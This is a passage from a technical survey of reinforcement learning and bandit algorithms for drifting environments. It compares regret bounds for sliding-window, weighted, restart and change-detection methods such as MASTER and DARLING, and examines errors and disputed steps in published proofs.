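The matrix Σ is the weighted sum of φφᵀ over past data plus a small multiple of the identity, and Σ̃ is the same sum with squared weights. The bonus is large for combinations of features that the learner has rarely tried recently. It grows again as the weights on old data shrink, so the learner returns to actions it has neglected. During the episode, the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value.

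Over K episodes, the regret is of order d^(5/4)·H²·B^(1/4)·K^(3/4), up to logarithms, and the computing time is of order d²·A·H·K². Neither depends on the number of states. But with d = 10, H = 10 and B = 10, the regret bound falls below the largest possible total reward only after 10^10 episodes, even ignoring constants. The learner also needs to know the budget to set η. With these values and K = 10^6, data lose about 63% of their weight after 1,000 episodes.

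### A false inequality

Early analyses of linear models derived the best possible rate, B^(1/3)·T^(2/3), using a false inequality. Correcting this error gave the exponent 3/4.

The error arose in linear bandits, which are linear MDPs with one-step episodes. Each action has a feature vector x and a mean reward of xᵀθ_t. If the learner applies least squares to a window of data, drift shifts its estimate of θ_t by

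V⁻¹ Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ(θ_s − θ_t), where V = λI + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ

and λ is a small positive constant. In the 2019 paper that introduced the problem, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu claimed that this shift is never longer than the path of θ within the window. That would be true of an ordinary average of past parameters. Least squares, however, weights the past parameters by matrices, and these can magnify the drift.

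*A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of examples with two nearly parallel actions. In one example, the learner chooses an action with features (0.1, 0.995) for 100 steps and then one with features (0.05, 0.999) for 400 steps. If θ changes by 0.1 between the two batches, the estimate of θ can shift by 0.33, because the learner attributes the difference in rewards to the small gap between the actions' features. With 100 times as many steps and even closer features, the same change can shift the estimate by 3.3.

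The faulty proof requires that V⁻¹A never lengthen a vector, where A is the sum of x_s x_sᵀ over the early part of the window. V⁻¹A has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Cheung and colleagues wrongly inferred from this that yᵀV⁻¹Ay is never negative, but V⁻¹A need not be symmetric. For example, the matrix M with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) has the same eigenvalues as the identity, yet yᵀMy = −8 for y = (1, 1).

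Russac, Vernade and Cappé repeated the error in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), as did an early version of Zhao and colleagues' own paper. Touati and Vincent independently found the same correction and credit Peng Zhao with discovering the problem.

For a window of W steps, the correction multiplies the drift term by √(dW/λ). Leaving out d, the regret changes from BW + T/√W to

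B·W^(3/2) + T/√W.

The two terms are now equal when W = √(T/B), and each is then B^(1/4)·T^(3/4). The window and rate scale with T and B as they do for SWUCRL2-CW, but there confidence widening caused the scaling.

Zhao and colleagues proved that no constant can replace the factor of √W in the inequality. This rules out the original proof, but they leave open whether the algorithms actually have higher regret. Tabular methods avoid the problem because each state-action pair has its own feature, so V is diagonal and least squares reduces to ordinary averages. Cheung and colleagues later kept their faster rate by assuming that the actions are orthogonal, which has the same effect.

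### Weighted methods in 2026

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) simplifies the weighted approach without improving its exponent. Earlier versions needed two matrices, like Σ and Σ̃ above, and a special probability inequality for weighted data. Wang and colleagues multiply each observation and its noise by the square root of the observation's weight, so the standard inequality applies and one matrix is enough.

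*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) gives a regret bound of order d^(3/4)·B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) for linear bandits, compared with d^(7/8)·B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) before. The paper attributes this gain to a discount factor that takes d into account, and notes that the older algorithm would benefit equally. The improvement is larger in generalized linear bandits, from B^(1/5)·T^(4/5) to B^(1/4)·T^(3/4). In these problems, a known function converts xᵀθ into the mean reward, such as the probability of a click. The paper also notes that the older method is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

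Wang and colleagues also give the first dynamic regret bound for MDPs with a multinomial logit model, which turns linear scores into positive probabilities that sum to 1. The bound contains a factor of 1/κ, where κ is at most the product of the probabilities of any two reachable next states. With ten reachable next states, this factor is at least 100.

A different type of algorithm achieves a faster rate. In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) divide the run into blocks of length W and treat θ as constant within each one, so drift appears as an error ε in the linear model. In each block they restart an algorithm that does not need ε as an input and whose regret over n steps is of order √n + nε. Since ε is at most proportional to the drift within the block, the total regret is again of order BW + T/√W, and the best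 choice of W gives a rate of B^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

This result allows the available actions to change at every step, a case Wang and colleagues had described as unresolved. But it covers only bandits. For linear MDPs, Wei and Luo's MASTER already reaches the same rate.

### Improving a policy gradually

OPT-WLSVI is a value-based method that estimates Q-values and always takes the action with the highest estimate. PROPO, the algorithm in *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021), instead adjusts a randomised policy a little after each episode. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(α·Q), where α is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

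PROPO estimates Q-values from a sliding window of recent data, with an optimism bonus. It also resets the policy to uniform random choice at regular intervals, because the policy is a product of all earlier updates and would otherwise still reflect old Q-values after the window has dropped the data used to estimate them.

Zhong and colleagues use a linear mixture MDP, in which p(s′|s,a) = ψ(s,a,s′)ᵀξ. An example is a mixture of d known simulators with unknown weights ξ. The budget is the sum of the Euclidean changes in ξ and in the reward parameters. Neither this class nor the class of linear MDPs above contains the other.

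PROPO's bound also depends on a second budget, B_π, for the total change in the optimal policy, which can be large even when the dynamics barely change. If the machine's failure probability switches fifty times between 0.149 and 0.151, on either side of the point where its two policies tie, the kernel varies by only 0.2 in total, but the optimal policy varies by 100. A value-based version, SW-LSVI-UCB, uses the same window, and its bound has no B_π term. PROPO's advantage is that it can handle rewards that change without limit, provided the learner sees the whole reward function after each step.

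Zhong and colleagues state a rate of B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for both algorithms under an assumption about the features, and B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) without it. As printed, the assumption requires only that an orthonormal basis can express every feature vector, which is always true. A stronger condition, that each feature vector is a multiple of one of the basis vectors, would avoid the magnified drift. Zhong and colleagues say that tabular MDPs satisfy their assumption, but even in tabular MDPs the transition features generally violate the stronger condition because they contain the changing value estimates. The slower B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) rate is therefore safer to rely on.

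### Smooth continuous dynamics

Linear models with known features do not suit many physical systems. Iten and colleagues study systems of the form x′ = f_k(x,u) + noise, where x is a continuous state, u is a control input and f_k is an unknown function that changes only between episodes. They assume that each f_k belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a set of functions built from a kernel that measures similarity between inputs. The norm in this space is small for smooth functions and large for rapidly varying ones. The budget is the sum of the norms of f_{k+1} − f_k over the run.

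The learner fits a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and input. The standard deviation shrinks as data accumulate, even if all the data are out of date, so it can be small where the prediction is wrong. The algorithm has two versions: R-OMBRL clears its data every W episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps only the data from the latest W episodes. Both choose the policy that maximizes the sum of predicted return and a bonus for visiting uncertain regions. Drift adds an error, but the bound on that error is the same for every policy, so the learner can ignore it when choosing one.

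For K episodes, the regret is of order

K·√(γ³/W) + γ·W^(3/2)·B,

where γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much W episodes of data can reveal about the dynamics. The drift term contains the same W^(3/2) as the corrected linear analysis. Iten and colleagues choose W in proportion to γ^(1/4)·√K, which requires the length of the run but not the budget. The resulting bound, γ^(11/8)·(1 + B)·K^(3/4), is proportional to 1 + B instead of B^(1/4), so it grows more slowly than K only if B grows more slowly than K^(1/4).

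The factor γ is also large in practice. For the common squared exponential kernel, it grows as (ln n)^(d+1), where n is the number of observations and d is the total number of state and input dimensions. With three state dimensions, one input and a million observations, this is (ln 10^6)^5, or about 500,000.

The experiments are stronger evidence for discarding data than the bound is. Iten and colleagues weakened the motors of a simulated pendulum and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, at three different rates. Both versions had much lower regret than a baseline that kept all its data. The researchers also tested R-OMBRL on a radio-controlled car that had to park, at first by drifting sideways at speed. The car's maximum throttle began to fall at episode 14, and by episode 30 R-OMBRL could still park it but the baseline could not.

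Most of these tests replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and the simulations treated the window and reset period as tunable settings. The drift also suited a variation budget because motor strength only declined, towards a fixed minimum, so its total variation stayed bounded however long the run lasted. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work.

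### The bounds in one notation

In the next table, T is the number of steps, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. The methods for linear models also require the features to be known, and those for logit and kernel models require the corresponding functions.

| Setting | Algorithm | What the budget B adds up | Regret | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, episodic | RestartQ-UCB | Largest reward change and largest L1 row change | H·(SAB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | B |
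| Linear bandit | Weighted least squares | Euclidean change in θ | d^(3/4)·B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | B |
| Linear bandit, changing actions | Restarts with adaptation to model error | Euclidean change in θ | d√T + d^(5/6)·B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | B |
| Linear MDP | OPT-WLSVI | Changes in θ and μ, as corrected above | d^(5/4)·H^(5/4)·B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | B |
| Linear mixture MDP | SW-LSVI-UCB | Euclidean change in the reward parameters and ξ | d·H·B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | B |
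| Linear mixture MDP | PROPO | The same, plus a separate B_π for the optimal policy | d·H·B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) + H^(4/3)·(B_π + √d·B)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | B and B_π |
| Multinomial logit MDP | Weighted estimation | Euclidean change in the reward and logit parameters | d·H·B^(1/4)·T^(3/4)/κ | B and κ |
| Smooth continuous dynamics | R-OMBRL, SW-OMBRL | Kernel-space norm of the change in f | γ^(11/8)·(1 + B)·T^(3/4), omitting factors of H | T and a bound on the norm of f |

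PROPO's second term applies when its two budgets are moderate. If they are very large, its regret bound is linear in T.

### Equal budgets do not mean equal drift

B measures something different in almost every row, so a smaller B does not mean a more stable system. In a tabular model, raising the machine's failure probability from 0.10 to 0.20 is an L1 change of 0.2. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* also sums L1 changes in the transition probabilities, so its budget does not depend on a choice of features.

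In a linear mixture model, the same rise in failure probability can have almost any size, depending on the known simulators. Suppose one simulator always produces a failure and the other never does. The mixing weights then move from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8), a Euclidean distance of 0.14. If the simulators instead have failure probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, the weights move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. The second description uses ten times as much of the variation budget for the same physical change.

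The kernel-space norm can differ even more from the size of the physical change. It limits how far the prediction can move at any point, but a change that never shifts the next state by more than a millimetre can still have a very large norm if it varies quickly from place to place. With the squared exponential kernel, even a steady wind that pushes a vehicle equally far in every state exceeds any finite budget, because the function space contains no constant function except zero.

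## Can an algorithm adapt without knowing the budget?

Nearly all the algorithms so far use the variation budget B to set a window length, a restart schedule or a discount factor, but an operator rarely knows B. Prior-free algorithms do not need it. Some try several settings and favour the ones that yield the most reward. Others keep learning from all their data until a statistical test suggests that the MDP has changed, and then restart.

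### Treating the settings as arms

Cheung and colleagues also proposed Bandit-over-RL, a method for tuning SWUCRL2-CW. It divides the run into blocks of M steps and treats each candidate pair of window W and widening η as an arm of a bandit. At the start of each block, it picks a pair and runs a fresh copy of SWUCRL2-CW with those settings. The total reward in the block is that arm's payoff. Because payoffs change as the MDP drifts, it chooses arms with a variant of Exp3, which does not assume that an arm's payoff has a fixed mean.

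Tuning reduces reward in two ways. The run has T/M blocks, each with a reward of up to M, so learning which of J pairs is best reduces total reward by about M·√(J·T/M) = √(JMT). Each copy also starts without data, so no window can be longer than M, and sampling error reduces total reward by at least about T/√M. Ignoring J, the two losses are equal when M = √T, and each is then T^(3/4).

Wei and Luo give the total regret of Bandit-over-RL as B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) + T^(3/4), leaving out the size of the MDP. The second term is the regret added by not knowing the budget. With T = 1,000,000 and B = 10, the first term is 56,200 and the second is 31,600. But a grid of ten windows and ten widening values has J = 100 pairs to choose from, and the factor √J raises the second term to 316,000. The learner incurs this regret even if nothing drifts.

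Double-Restart Q-UCB, by Mao and colleagues, tunes the restart schedule of RestartQ-UCB in a similar way. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, list its regret for an episodic MDP with L abrupt changes. Converted from episodes to steps, it is of order

H·(SAL)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + H^(3/4)·T^(3/4).

Under drift, B replaces L, as in the bound for RestartQ-UCB. With 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps, ten changes and a million steps, the first term is about 737,000 and the second about 178,000. The second term grows faster, but it exceeds the first only after about 2.6 × 10^13 steps. At realistic horizons, the bound for this problem therefore depends more on the number of states and actions than on not knowing the budget.

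### How MASTER detects change

Wei and Luo designed MASTER to avoid the T^(3/4) term. It is a black-box method, so it can run many different learning algorithms without redesigning them. The algorithm it runs must produce an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward at every step. While drift is small, this estimate must not fall below the best reward by more than the drift. After t steps, the average gap between the estimates and the rewards the learner collects must also be at most ρ(t) plus the drift. For most algorithms, ρ(t) is proportional to 1/√t.

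A change can break these conditions in two ways. If the learner's current policy gets worse, the learner observes its rewards fall below the estimates. If a policy it no longer uses gets better, the learner has no data that would reveal the change. Adaptive restarts have the same weakness. For example, an operator might run the factory machine gently because it fails with probability 0.20 at full speed. If maintenance then lowers this probability to 0.10, full speed becomes the better policy, but the operator can discover this only by trying it again.

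MASTER therefore keeps starting new copies of the base algorithm, each of which explores from scratch. It works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In a block of 2^n steps, one copy runs for the whole block. For every shorter length 2^m, MASTER divides the block into intervals of that length and starts a copy in each interval with probability ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m). The next table shows the schedule for a block of 1,024 steps when ρ(t) = 1/√t.

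| Length of copy | Intervals in the block | Probability of a copy | Expected number of copies | Expected steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 512 |
| 64 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 256 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 128 |
| 4 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 | 64 |

At each step, the shortest copy that covers the step chooses the action and learns from the result. Longer copies pause and later resume where they stopped. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, while small changes take longer to distinguish from noise.

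The algorithm restarts based on two tests. Let U be the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began, and let ρ̂(t) = 6·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ)·ρ(t), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

- Test 1 runs whenever a copy of length 2^m finishes. MASTER restarts if the average reward during that copy is at least U + 9ρ̂(2^m), since the best policy must then have improved.
- Test 2 runs at every step. MASTER restarts if the average gap between estimates and rewards since the block began is at least 3ρ̂(t), where t is the number of steps in the block so far.

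Neither test uses the budget or the number of changes. Wei and Luo report a regret bound equal to the smaller of √(LT) and B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stationary periods. The second rate comes from dividing the run into stretches of n_i steps, each just long enough for its drift b_i to reach 1/√n_i. Within a stretch, drift is no larger than sampling error, so regret is about √n_i. Every completed stretch satisfies b_i²·n_i ≥ 1, which limits the number of stretches to about B^(2/3)·T^(1/3). Total regret, the sum of the √n_i, is then at most about B^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With B = 10 and a million steps, there are at most about 464 stretches, the same as the number of batches in the lower bound for bandits.

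The announced bound grows faster with the episode length H than the bound for RestartQ-UCB. When the base algorithm is Q-UCB, an optimistic form of Q-learning, the drift term is H^(5/3)·(SAB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), while RestartQ-UCB has H instead of H^(5/3).

### Extra conditions for average reward

In an average-reward MDP, the state does not reset, so a paused copy may resume in a different state from the one where it paused. Wei and Luo account for this in their analysis by using the fact that the learner can travel between any two states in a limited time.

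They also replace fixed confidence widening with an adaptive version. Before each new policy, the base algorithm starts with η = 1/T and doubles it until the bias span of the optimistic model is at most twice an assumed diameter. It adds up the widening over time and signals a restart if the total gets too large, because a nearly stationary MDP would not require that much widening.

This procedure requires the largest diameter D_max. If the learner knows B or L but not D_max, it can start with a guess of 1 and double it whenever the number of restarts exceeds the limit for a correct guess. For a known budget, that limit is 1 + 3·(B²T/(S²A))^(1/3), or about 190 restarts for 10 states, 4 actions, B = 10 and a million steps. If the learner knows none of these quantities, Wei and Luo tune the assumed diameter with Bandit-over-RL, which brings back the T^(3/4) term. They leave open whether any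 algorithm can avoid that term in this case.

### Tests that cannot fire

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can measure a gap larger than 1. But in a run of a million steps, a copy of 1,024 steps triggers Test 1 only if it beats U by at least 488. Even a copy that lasts the whole run would need a gap of more than 15.

Gerogiannis and colleagues used this in 2024 to calculate how long a run has to be before detection is possible. For Test 1 to fire at all, T must satisfy

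√T ≥ 54·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ).

Even with δ close to 1, which would make the guarantee worthless, this requires at least 1.24 billion steps, or 39 years at one decision per second. The requirement rises to 143 billion steps for a two-armed bandit with Wei and Luo's proposed base algorithm, and to about 313 billion if the measured gaps cannot exceed 0.1.

The figure of 1.24 billion applies to Test 1. Test 2's threshold is one third as high, and by the same calculation it could fire after about 80 million steps. But Test 2 cannot detect that an untried action has improved, which is why MASTER has Test 1.

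Gerogiannis and colleagues also showed that MASTER's regret bound is at least

24·(log₂T + 1)·log T·√T·(1 + 15·log T),

which exceeds T until about 4 × 10^14 steps. At a million steps, it is more than 1,400 times the largest possible regret. This problem is not unique to MASTER, since the bound for Variation-aware UCRL takes even longer to become useful. But Variation-aware UCRL still discards old data on schedule in a short run, whereas MASTER's tests never trigger a restart. All that remains is its random schedule of new copies.

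Their simulations of bandits with abrupt changes were consistent with this analysis. MASTER behaved much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Methods that used standard change detection tests consistently outperformed both MASTER and a random-restart method given information about the changes. Lowering MASTER's thresholds could make its tests trigger, but the proof would no longer apply to the modified algorithm.

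### A disputed step in MASTER's proof

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in Lemma 17 of Wei and Luo's proof. The lemma concerns how long MASTER takes to start a copy that can reveal a harmful change. At the start of each interval of length 2^m, MASTER starts a copy with probability q = ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m), and the lemma bounds the number of intervals that pass before it first does so.

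The proof assumes that the coin for step t succeeds with probability q, given that the block is still running at step t. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that conditioning on the block still running changes the coin's distribution. A block ends early when a test fires, and the tests depend on which copies have started, so when a block ends depends on the coins. The researchers conclude that the coins are no longer independent, that the regret bound is invalid, and that an easy repair is unlikely. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeat the conclusion in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, but the two papers share three authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

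The objection as stated does not invalidate the lemma. Whether the block is still running at step t depends only on tests before step t, and so only on copies that had already started. The coin for step t has had no effect yet, so it still succeeds with probability q.

A block's survival is evidence about its earlier coin flips. If q = 1/8 and a block is still running 20 flips after a harmful change, probably none of the 20 succeeded. But the proof only has to bound the probability that 20 flips take place and all fail. Multiplying the conditional probabilities flip by flip shows that this is at most (7/8)^20, or about 7%, even if the flips are not independent of the block's eventual length.

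The lemma has a real dependence elsewhere. The lemma starts counting flips at the first step where the best achievable reward exceeds the current estimate by a certain margin. That estimate comes from the active copy, which may have started at that step. A new copy is optimistic, so its estimate is too high for the gap to appear. The first flip counted is therefore more likely to be a failure than q implies.

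Leaving that flip out of the count solves the problem and adds at most 2^m steps of delay in each nearly stationary stretch. The regret bound already contains a term of that order, so the lemma, as Gerogiannis and colleagues reproduce it, appears repairable. Until someone publishes a full corrected proof, MASTER's rates are plausible but not settled.

Several prior-free drift bounds for MDPs do not depend on this lemma. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP. Gerogiannis and colleagues list ADA-LSVI-UCB-Restart, a method by Zhou and colleagues, as prior-free. R-OMBRL is the method for smooth continuous dynamics from the previous section.

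| Setting | Method | Regret under drift | Depends on Lemma 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, average reward | Bandit-over-RL with SWUCRL2-CW | B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) + T^(3/4) | No |
| Tabular, episodic | Double-Restart Q-UCB | B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | No |
| Linear, episodic | ADA-LSVI-UCB-Restart | B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | No |
| Smooth continuous dynamics | R-OMBRL | (1 + B)·T^(3/4) | No |
| Tabular or linear, episodic | MASTER | B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T | Yes |
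| Tabular, average reward, known D_max | MASTER with UCRL | B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T | Yes |

All the undisputed bounds contain T^(3/4). The dispute also affects MASTER's results for learners that know the budget, including the B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) rate for linear MDPs. The same rate for a plain sliding window in a tabular MDP is unaffected because its proof uses no random schedule.

Another prior-free method, by Cheng, Yang and Liang, covers MDPs whose transition probabilities have a hidden linear structure. Their analysis assumes that every action leads to every state with probability at least p_min > 0. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that this is impossible with infinitely many states. With S states, p_min is at most 1/S. The regret bound contains 1/p_min, so it depends on S, which a linear model is supposed to avoid.

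### What abrupt changes cost at best

DARLING is designed for abrupt changes, for which Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved lower bounds. Their construction, like those for drift, divides the K episodes into equal segments with a new problem in each. The learner moves down a tree of states and picks an action at one of the leaves. The action usually leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, but one combination of leaf, action and step reaches the good state with probability 1/2 + ε. In some versions of the problem, another combination, which the learner rarely tries, reaches it with probability 1/2 + 2ε.

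Finding the best of about SAH combinations takes about SAH/ε² episodes, so a learner cannot reliably find it in a segment of n episodes if ε is about √(SAH/n). Each episode then adds about εH to the regret, which comes to √(SAH³n) over the segment. With L changes, the total regret is of order √(SAH³LK), or H·√(SALT) in terms of the total number of steps T. For linear MDPs with d features, the lower bound is d·H·√(LT).

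The next table uses the earlier example of 10 states, 4 actions, 10-step episodes, 10 changes and a million steps. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret with L abrupt changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Double-Restart Q-UCB | H·(SAL)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + H^(3/4)·T^(3/4) | 915,000 |
| MASTER with Q-UCB | H²·√(SALT) | 2,000,000 |
| DARLING | H·√(SALT) | 200,000 |
| Lower bound | H·√(SALT) | 200,000 |

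### Random probing in DARLING

DARLING separates learning from change detection. Most of the time, it runs a learning algorithm for stationary MDPs. At regular intervals, it inserts a probing episode in which it picks every action uniformly at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to look for changes.

For every combination of state, action and step, DARLING keeps one list of observed rewards and S lists of transitions, one for each possible next state. Each transition list records a 1 if the system moved to that state and a 0 otherwise. A change in the MDP shifts the mean of at least one list.

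After each new observation, DARLING applies a generalized likelihood ratio test to the list. For a list of n observations, the test considers every way to split it into an earlier and a later part and computes

GLR = max_j [ j·kl(x̄_early, x̄) + (n − j)·kl(x̄_late, x̄) ].

Here j is the number of observations in the earlier part, the x̄ terms are the averages of the two parts and of the whole list, and kl measures how poorly the overall average fits the average of one part. If the result exceeds a threshold, DARLING erases everything at the end of the episode and starts again. In the experiments, the threshold was log(n^(3/2)·√K).

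The test needs a lot of data to detect moderate changes. With K = 50,000, detecting a rise in the machine's failure probability from 0.10 to 0.20 typically takes about 830 observations before the change and 830 after it. DARLING collects these only while probing, and only when it happens to choose full speed for a working machine at the relevant step.

More probing speeds up detection but wastes more episodes on random actions. After k − 1 restarts, DARLING probes in a fraction

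α_k = √(kSAH)/(2·√K·log²K)

of the episodes. With L changes, probing then costs at most about √(SAH³LK)/log²K, which is within the order of the lower bound. The formula uses the number of restarts so far, so it needs neither the number of changes nor their size.

### Separation and reachability

DARLING matches the lower bound only under two further conditions. Changes must be far enough apart for the test to collect enough data before and after each one, and random actions must reach each state at each step of the episode with at least some probability p_min.

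As printed, the second condition cannot hold for an MDP with more than one state, because each episode starts in a single given state and the learner cannot be in any other at the first step. Requiring the condition only for states reachable at each step would fix this, but random actions can still rarely reach distant states. In the combination lock, where a wrong action ends all progress, each random choice between two actions succeeds less than half the time. With 20 steps, fewer than one in a million probing episodes would reach the end.

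The separation condition is also hard to meet. Suppose an MDP has 10 states, 2 actions and 5-step episodes, and random actions visit all states equally often, so p_min has its largest possible value of 0.1. The proof then requires more than 200·log K probing episodes before the first change. At DARLING's probing rate, collecting them takes more than 40·√K·log³K episodes in total, which fits into a run of K episodes only if K exceeds about 650 billion. DARLING's guarantee thus has a similar limitation to MASTER's, whose theoretical thresholds are too high for practical use.

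For linear MDPs, DARLING only has to monitor d state-action pairs with linearly independent features, since any change in the parameters affects at least one of these pairs. It tracks rewards and the average features of the next state. DARLING matches the lower bound only if random actions reach each of these pairs with probability at least 1/(2d). The d pairs then account for at least half of all visits, which is unlikely in a large state space unless the system keeps returning to the same few states.

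The same group's bandit method, DAL, replaces random episodes with a fixed list of actions that the learner repeats at intervals. In a d-dimensional linear bandit, d linearly independent actions are enough. With continuous actions and smoothly varying rewards, DAL needs a grid of actions, and it can miss changes that are too small or too local to appear on that grid. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that basing the grid on the smallest change would require prior knowledge, so they fix the grid in advance and limit the guarantee to changes it can detect.

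### DARLING's experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five tabular and five linear MDPs over 50,000 episodes. In the tests with abrupt changes, the changes came about every 76, 660 or 5,740 episodes on average, and the hardest setting averaged 659 changes. DARLING collected more reward than MASTER and the other baselines in every one of these tests. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that in almost all of them, the conditions of DARLING's theorem did not hold.

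It also performed well under gradual drift, and it beat RestartQ-UCB on the tabular tasks. But in four of those five tasks, only the rewards drifted. In the fifth, the combination lock, the probability that the first action leads to a given path moved steadily from 0.98 to 0.02, a transition budget of only 1.92 over the whole run.

The stated settings make it doubtful that detection produced these gains. Each probing episode adds at most one observation to any list. Since GLR cannot exceed n·log 2, the test needs at least 14 observations to detect a change, even if a probability jumps from 0 to 1. The next table shows how many probing episodes the formula for α_1 allows.

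| Task | States, actions, steps | One probing episode every | Probing episodes in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 10, 2, 5 | 5,236 episodes | 10 |
| DeepSea | 11, 2, 5 | 4,992 episodes | 11 |
| Forked RiverSwim | 11, 3, 12 | 2,631 episodes | 20 |
| FourRoom | 40, 4, 10 | 1,309 episodes | 39 |
| NRoom | 84, 4, 18 | 674 episodes | 75 |

The test cannot detect a change in the combination lock or DeepSea. It cannot detect one in the linear tasks either, because a similar formula allows only four probing episodes there. In the other three tasks, detection is very unlikely because random actions spread the few observations over hundreds or thousands of lists, and only rewards at distant goals change.

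Unless the software probed more often than the paper states, DARLING in effect ran its base algorithms (UCB-MQ for the tabular tasks and LSVI-UCB++ for the linear ones) without restarts. Both are newer and more efficient than the algorithms inside most of the baselines. The comparison did not test either one alone, so it cannot separate the benefit of a better learner from the benefit of detecting changes.

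DARLING has no regret guarantee under drift. Its theorem assumes that the MDP stays constant between changes, and its test is designed to detect a single jump in the mean. Slow drift can eventually trigger the test, but by then the learner has already used outdated data for some time, and the theorem does not bound the resulting loss of reward.

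## What does an incorrect budget cost?

If the variation budget is wrong, a learner chooses a window that is too long or too short, and its regret bound rises gradually with the error. A robust planner prepares for the wrong set of kernels. It can lose its guarantee if the set is too small, and it may give up reward for protection it does not need if the set is too large. Some risks remain even when the budget is correct, because a regret bound limits only total lost reward.

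### A wrong number in the window formula

The learner sets the balanced window, (T/B)^(2/3), using its assumed budget, but the loss from stale data depends on the actual variation. If the learner underestimates B by a factor of k, its window is k^(2/3) times too long, which multiplies the balanced regret bound by (k + 1)/(2k^(1/3)), ignoring constants. If it overestimates B by a factor of k, the window is k^(2/3) times too short, and the bound is multiplied by (k + 1)/(2k^(2/3)).

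The next table uses T = 1,000,000 and a true budget of 10.

| Assumed budget | Window | Stale data | Sampling error | Sum relative to the correct budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (1,000 times too low) | 215,443 | 2,150,000 | 2,150 | 50 |
| 1.25 (8 times too low) | 8,618 | 86,200 | 10,800 | 2.25 |
| 10 (correct) | 2,154 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 1 |
| 80 (8 times too high) | 539 | 5,390 | 43,100 | 1.125 |
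| 10,000 (1,000 times too high) | 22 | 215 | 215,000 | 5 |

With the lowest budget, the sum exceeds T and so gives no useful bound on regret, but with the highest, regret is still at most about 22% of T. Doubling the correct budget lowers the sum by 6%, because the balanced window is slightly longer than the one that minimises the formula.

An operator who is unsure of the budget B should therefore err on the high side. If B could be anywhere between 1 and 1,000, assuming 100 keeps the bound within a factor of 2.6 of the balanced bound, while assuming the geometric midpoint, about 32, keeps it only within a factor of 5.2.

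The error can also grow during the run. Suppose the learner assumes B = 1, but the system drifts by 0.0001 at every step. The budget is right for 10,000 steps but 100 times too low for a million, where the bound exceeds T. With the correct window for the longer run, 464 steps, the formula gives a loss of about 9% per step.

### Published bounds for a low or missing budget

Cheung and colleagues give a version of SWUCRL2-CW that does not use the budget B. It sets W = S^(2/3)·√A·√T and η = √(W/T), which amounts to assuming B = 1. The regret bound then has a factor of B + 1 instead of B^(1/4). With B = 10 and a million steps, and ignoring factors that depend on the size of the MDP, the bound rises from 56,200 to 348,000. For the same number of steps, it exceeds T once B is above about 31. The formula for η also contains a misprint, since its final expression equals W/T instead of √(W/T). Using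 that value would make the bound proportional to B·T.

Variation-aware UCRL uses variation figures in two places, and errors affect each differently. One is the restart schedule, where the length of phases late in the run is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3). Here V is the assumed total variation, so the factors in the table apply to this schedule too.

The other is the widening of the confidence sets. If they are widened too little or not at all, the bound by Ortner and colleagues depends on the diameter of the mixed MDPs, which may be infinite, instead of D. The earlier argument for plain windows limits the damage here too, because counting every phase with a transition variation above 1/D as lost adds at most a term of the same order as the existing drift term.

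Too much widening is worse than too little. The drift term in the proof is proportional to the sum of the true and assumed variation, so overestimating the variation in every phase by a factor of 8 multiplies this term by 4.5. It is therefore safer to overestimate the variation when setting the restart schedule and to underestimate it when setting the widening.

### When the kernel leaves the uncertainty set

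Suppose a robust planner has computed its worst-case values, but every row of the true kernel can lie up to an L1 distance ε outside the uncertainty set. The true next-state distribution then differs from a permitted one by moving at most ε/2 of the probability. If the worst-case values of any two states differ by at most h, this lowers the expected value by at most γ·(ε/2)·h in one step. The same can happen at every later step, so the return falls below the guarantee by at most

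γ·ε·h/(2(1 − γ)).

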